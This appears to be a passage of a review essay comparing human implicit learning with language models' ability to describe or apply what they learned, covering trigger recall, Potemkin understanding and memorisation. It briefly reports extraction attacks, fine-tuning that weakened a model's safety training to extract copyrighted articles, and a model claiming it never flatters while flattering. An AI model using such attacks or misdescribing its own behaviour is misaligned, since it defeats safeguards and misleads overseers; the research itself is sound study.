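Psychologists can't enlarge a learner's brain and repeat a test, but researchers can do something similar by comparing language models of different sizes. The evidence on whether larger models report on themselves better is mixed. Only the largest of Atkinson's Qwen3 models learned to report its weights, yet the smaller GPT-4o mini reported its preferences almost as well as GPT-4o. Betley, Bao and colleagues leave the effect of size on self-description to future work.

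Adults' inability to state the rules of their syntax looks fairly permanent, but a model's inability may disappear in a larger version. The inference from people to models is therefore weakest when we treat one model's failure as a limit on all models.

### Fragments without rules, gist without examples

Set side by side, the grammar studies and the fine-tuning studies seem to show opposite patterns.

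| | People who studied letter strings | Models fine-tuned on examples of a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pattern | Mostly can't state the rules | Can state the gist, such as "I take risks" |
| How firm is this? | Firm, but they may not have learned the full rules | Firm for broad policies with familiar names, but not for arbitrary ones |
| Particulars | Recognise letter pairs and remember some strings | Don't name the trigger by default; recall of examples is unclear |
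| How firm is this? | Firm for recognition, but disputed whether they use this knowledge to judge strings | Fairly firm for the trigger, weak for the examples |

The claim that models can't recall their training examples is the weakest entry. Most of the evidence comes from privacy and copyright research, where extraction attacks use prompts or extra training to make a model reproduce text it has memorised. In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, Salerno (2025) attacked code-writing models before and after fine-tuning. He retrieved 54.9% of the extractable pre-training data from StarCoder2-15B before fine-tuning and 23.5% after. He could also extract fine-tuning data, especially from smaller models.

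A model may also hold text that it doesn't produce when asked. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT to weaken its safety training and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles. The result shows that a refusal or a blank answer is weak evidence that a model no longer holds a text. It doesn't show that models can recall fine-tuning examples, because the model had memorised the articles in its earlier training.

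Reproducing text also differs from remembering having learned it. A model that completes a training question word for word may be unable to say that the question was in its training, much as a person can recite a prayer without remembering the lesson in which they learned it. To fill the gap in the table, researchers could show a fine-tuned model a mixture of real training questions and similar new ones and ask which it had seen, as Perruchet and Pacteau did with letter pairs.

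The evidence about triggers has a similar complication. Betley and colleagues' models couldn't name their trigger unprompted, but they were more likely to pick the right one from a list, just as people find recognition easier than recall. The models could also name the trigger after training that included some examples in reversed order.

Much of the apparent reversal may come from the materials. An artificial grammar has no ordinary name but is made of letters that anyone can say, whereas risk-taking has a name but its examples are long questions about money. People would probably find it easy to describe a policy of always taking the riskier bet. GPT-3 learned simple rules for labelling strings but couldn't state them, so models can show the human pattern too. The fairest comparison would give people and models the same letter strings, then ask both about the rules, the letter pairs and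 the individual strings.

Model size could also matter. Small models leaked more of their fine-tuning data in Salerno's study and were worse at reporting arbitrary preferences in Atkinson's. A small model might therefore look more like the people in grammar studies, able to give examples but not the rule. The two studies used different models and tasks, so this is only a guess.

### Stating a rule without applying it

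Models also fail in the opposite way, by stating a rule correctly but not following it. For example, in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) describe how GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, and then seemed to recognise that they didn't.

They borrow the name from Potemkin villages, which were elaborate facades with nothing behind them. Their argument concerns what a test can show. Let $f^*$ be the correct way of deciding what counts as an instance of a concept. A set of questions $S$ is a keystone if, for every interpretation $f$ that a person might hold,

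$$f(x) = f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x \in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = f^*$$

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must understand the concept. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get both the definition and her own haikus wrong. A model has Potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone questions correctly but still misunderstands the concept.

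To look for such cases, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could use it:

| Task | Reported failure rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
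| Edit something into or out of being an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The first row differs because the researchers doubled its error rate. Guessing would get half the answers right, so the doubling gives guessing a score of 1. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, halves all three rates to undo this, but the paper describes doubling only the first.

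The post's main objection is stronger. Students also memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition isn't a keystone for people either, and Mancoridis and colleagues didn't measure how often people fail their tasks. They did test a harder keystone that also required several correct answers about examples, but found only a modest improvement. That supports the finding that definitions are a poor guide to whether these models can apply a concept, but it can't show that people differ from them. The post still expresses doubt that people would fail as often as the models did.

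A second test better distinguishes a mistaken concept from an inconsistent one. The researchers had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate query which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and o3-mini about 2%. So not all models are this inconsistent, and reasoning before answering may reduce the inconsistency. But DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first, produced wrong examples about as often as DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't. These models are old, and current ones may have different rates.

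Later studies found the same gap in other tasks, for several different reasons:

- *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested models in a Hotelling market, a textbook game in which sellers compete by choosing where to locate. GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy in roughly 30% of cases and carried it out in one of 135. GPT-5-mini did better. In one condition it described the strategy and carried it out equally often, though apparently not always in the same cases, so it sometimes acted correctly after a wrong description.
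- *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) gave models a procedure to follow. Average accuracy was about 43% lower for 95 steps than for 5. A person who knows long division can also lose her place, so this may be a failure of endurance rather than understanding.
- *ImplicitMemBench* (2026) gives a model a new rule and a few examples, followed by 15 misleading turns of conversation, and then tests whether it applies the rule at the first attempt. It starts from the observation that models often fall back on old habits when a new rule contradicts them, much as a driver abroad may drift to the wrong side of the road.
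- *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compares what a model judges right as an observer with what it does as the agent in the same situation. A model that condemns an action and then takes it may have all the skill it needs.

Only some of these resemble a person who knows a rule before she has the skill. A learner driver can recite the steps for changing gear and still stall the car. On Anderson's account, which *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026) draws on, practice gradually turns the instructions into a skill. A model's weights don't change during a conversation, so writing poems there won't make it a better poet unless someone trains it on the results.

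*InvestPhilBench* (2026), a test of whether models can apply the methods of expert investors, uses Anderson's theory to explain the failure. It argues that text supplies stated knowledge but no practice, so models trained on text can't turn that knowledge into skill. This seems too strong, because text is full of worked examples, and Atkinson's models learned to choose well from examples alone, without a stated rule to practise. A simpler explanation, which fits Claude's account of its addition, is that models learn to state a rule from some texts and to follow it from others.

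Studies of human implicit learning mostly look for learned behaviour that people can't describe, but researchers studying a model must also check whether it behaves as it describes. For example, a model may report that it never flatters users and still flatter them.

### Does the analogy inform or mislead?

Budding makes the most explicit case for applying a concept from the study of people, tacit knowledge, to models. She distinguishes tacit knowledge of a rule from merely behaving in line with it. For example, a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might fit both a rule about ears and a rule about pupils, but its tacit knowledge is whichever rule produces its answers.

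But Budding calls such knowledge tacit because an outside observer has to work to find it, not because its holder can't state it. Her argument gives a way to explain a model's behaviour, but no reason to expect that the model can't describe it.

The better argument for the analogy is that researchers can use the same tests on models. They can apply Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers, much as *Strangers to Themselves* did, and the information criterion. Geiping also notes that an old doubt about human introspection applies equally to models: people may infer their inner states from outside evidence.

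Mancoridis and colleagues offer the strongest argument that the analogy misleads, though they don't discuss implicit learning. If models can go wrong in ways that people don't, a test built around human errors may measure something else in a model. Arthur Reber could draw conclusions from his participants' failure to state the rules partly because his experiment hadn't made them less able to say the letters. Agarwal's training, by contrast, made his model less able to produce the words it needed. A model's answers about itself can also change when researchers remove the chat template, even though what it has learned stays the same.

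These arguments conflict less than they seem to. Researchers can use an observer test on a model without assuming that it resembles a person. They do need that assumption to predict, from people's inability to describe their habits, that a model can't describe its own. The differences in output, prior vocabulary and size weaken that assumption most.
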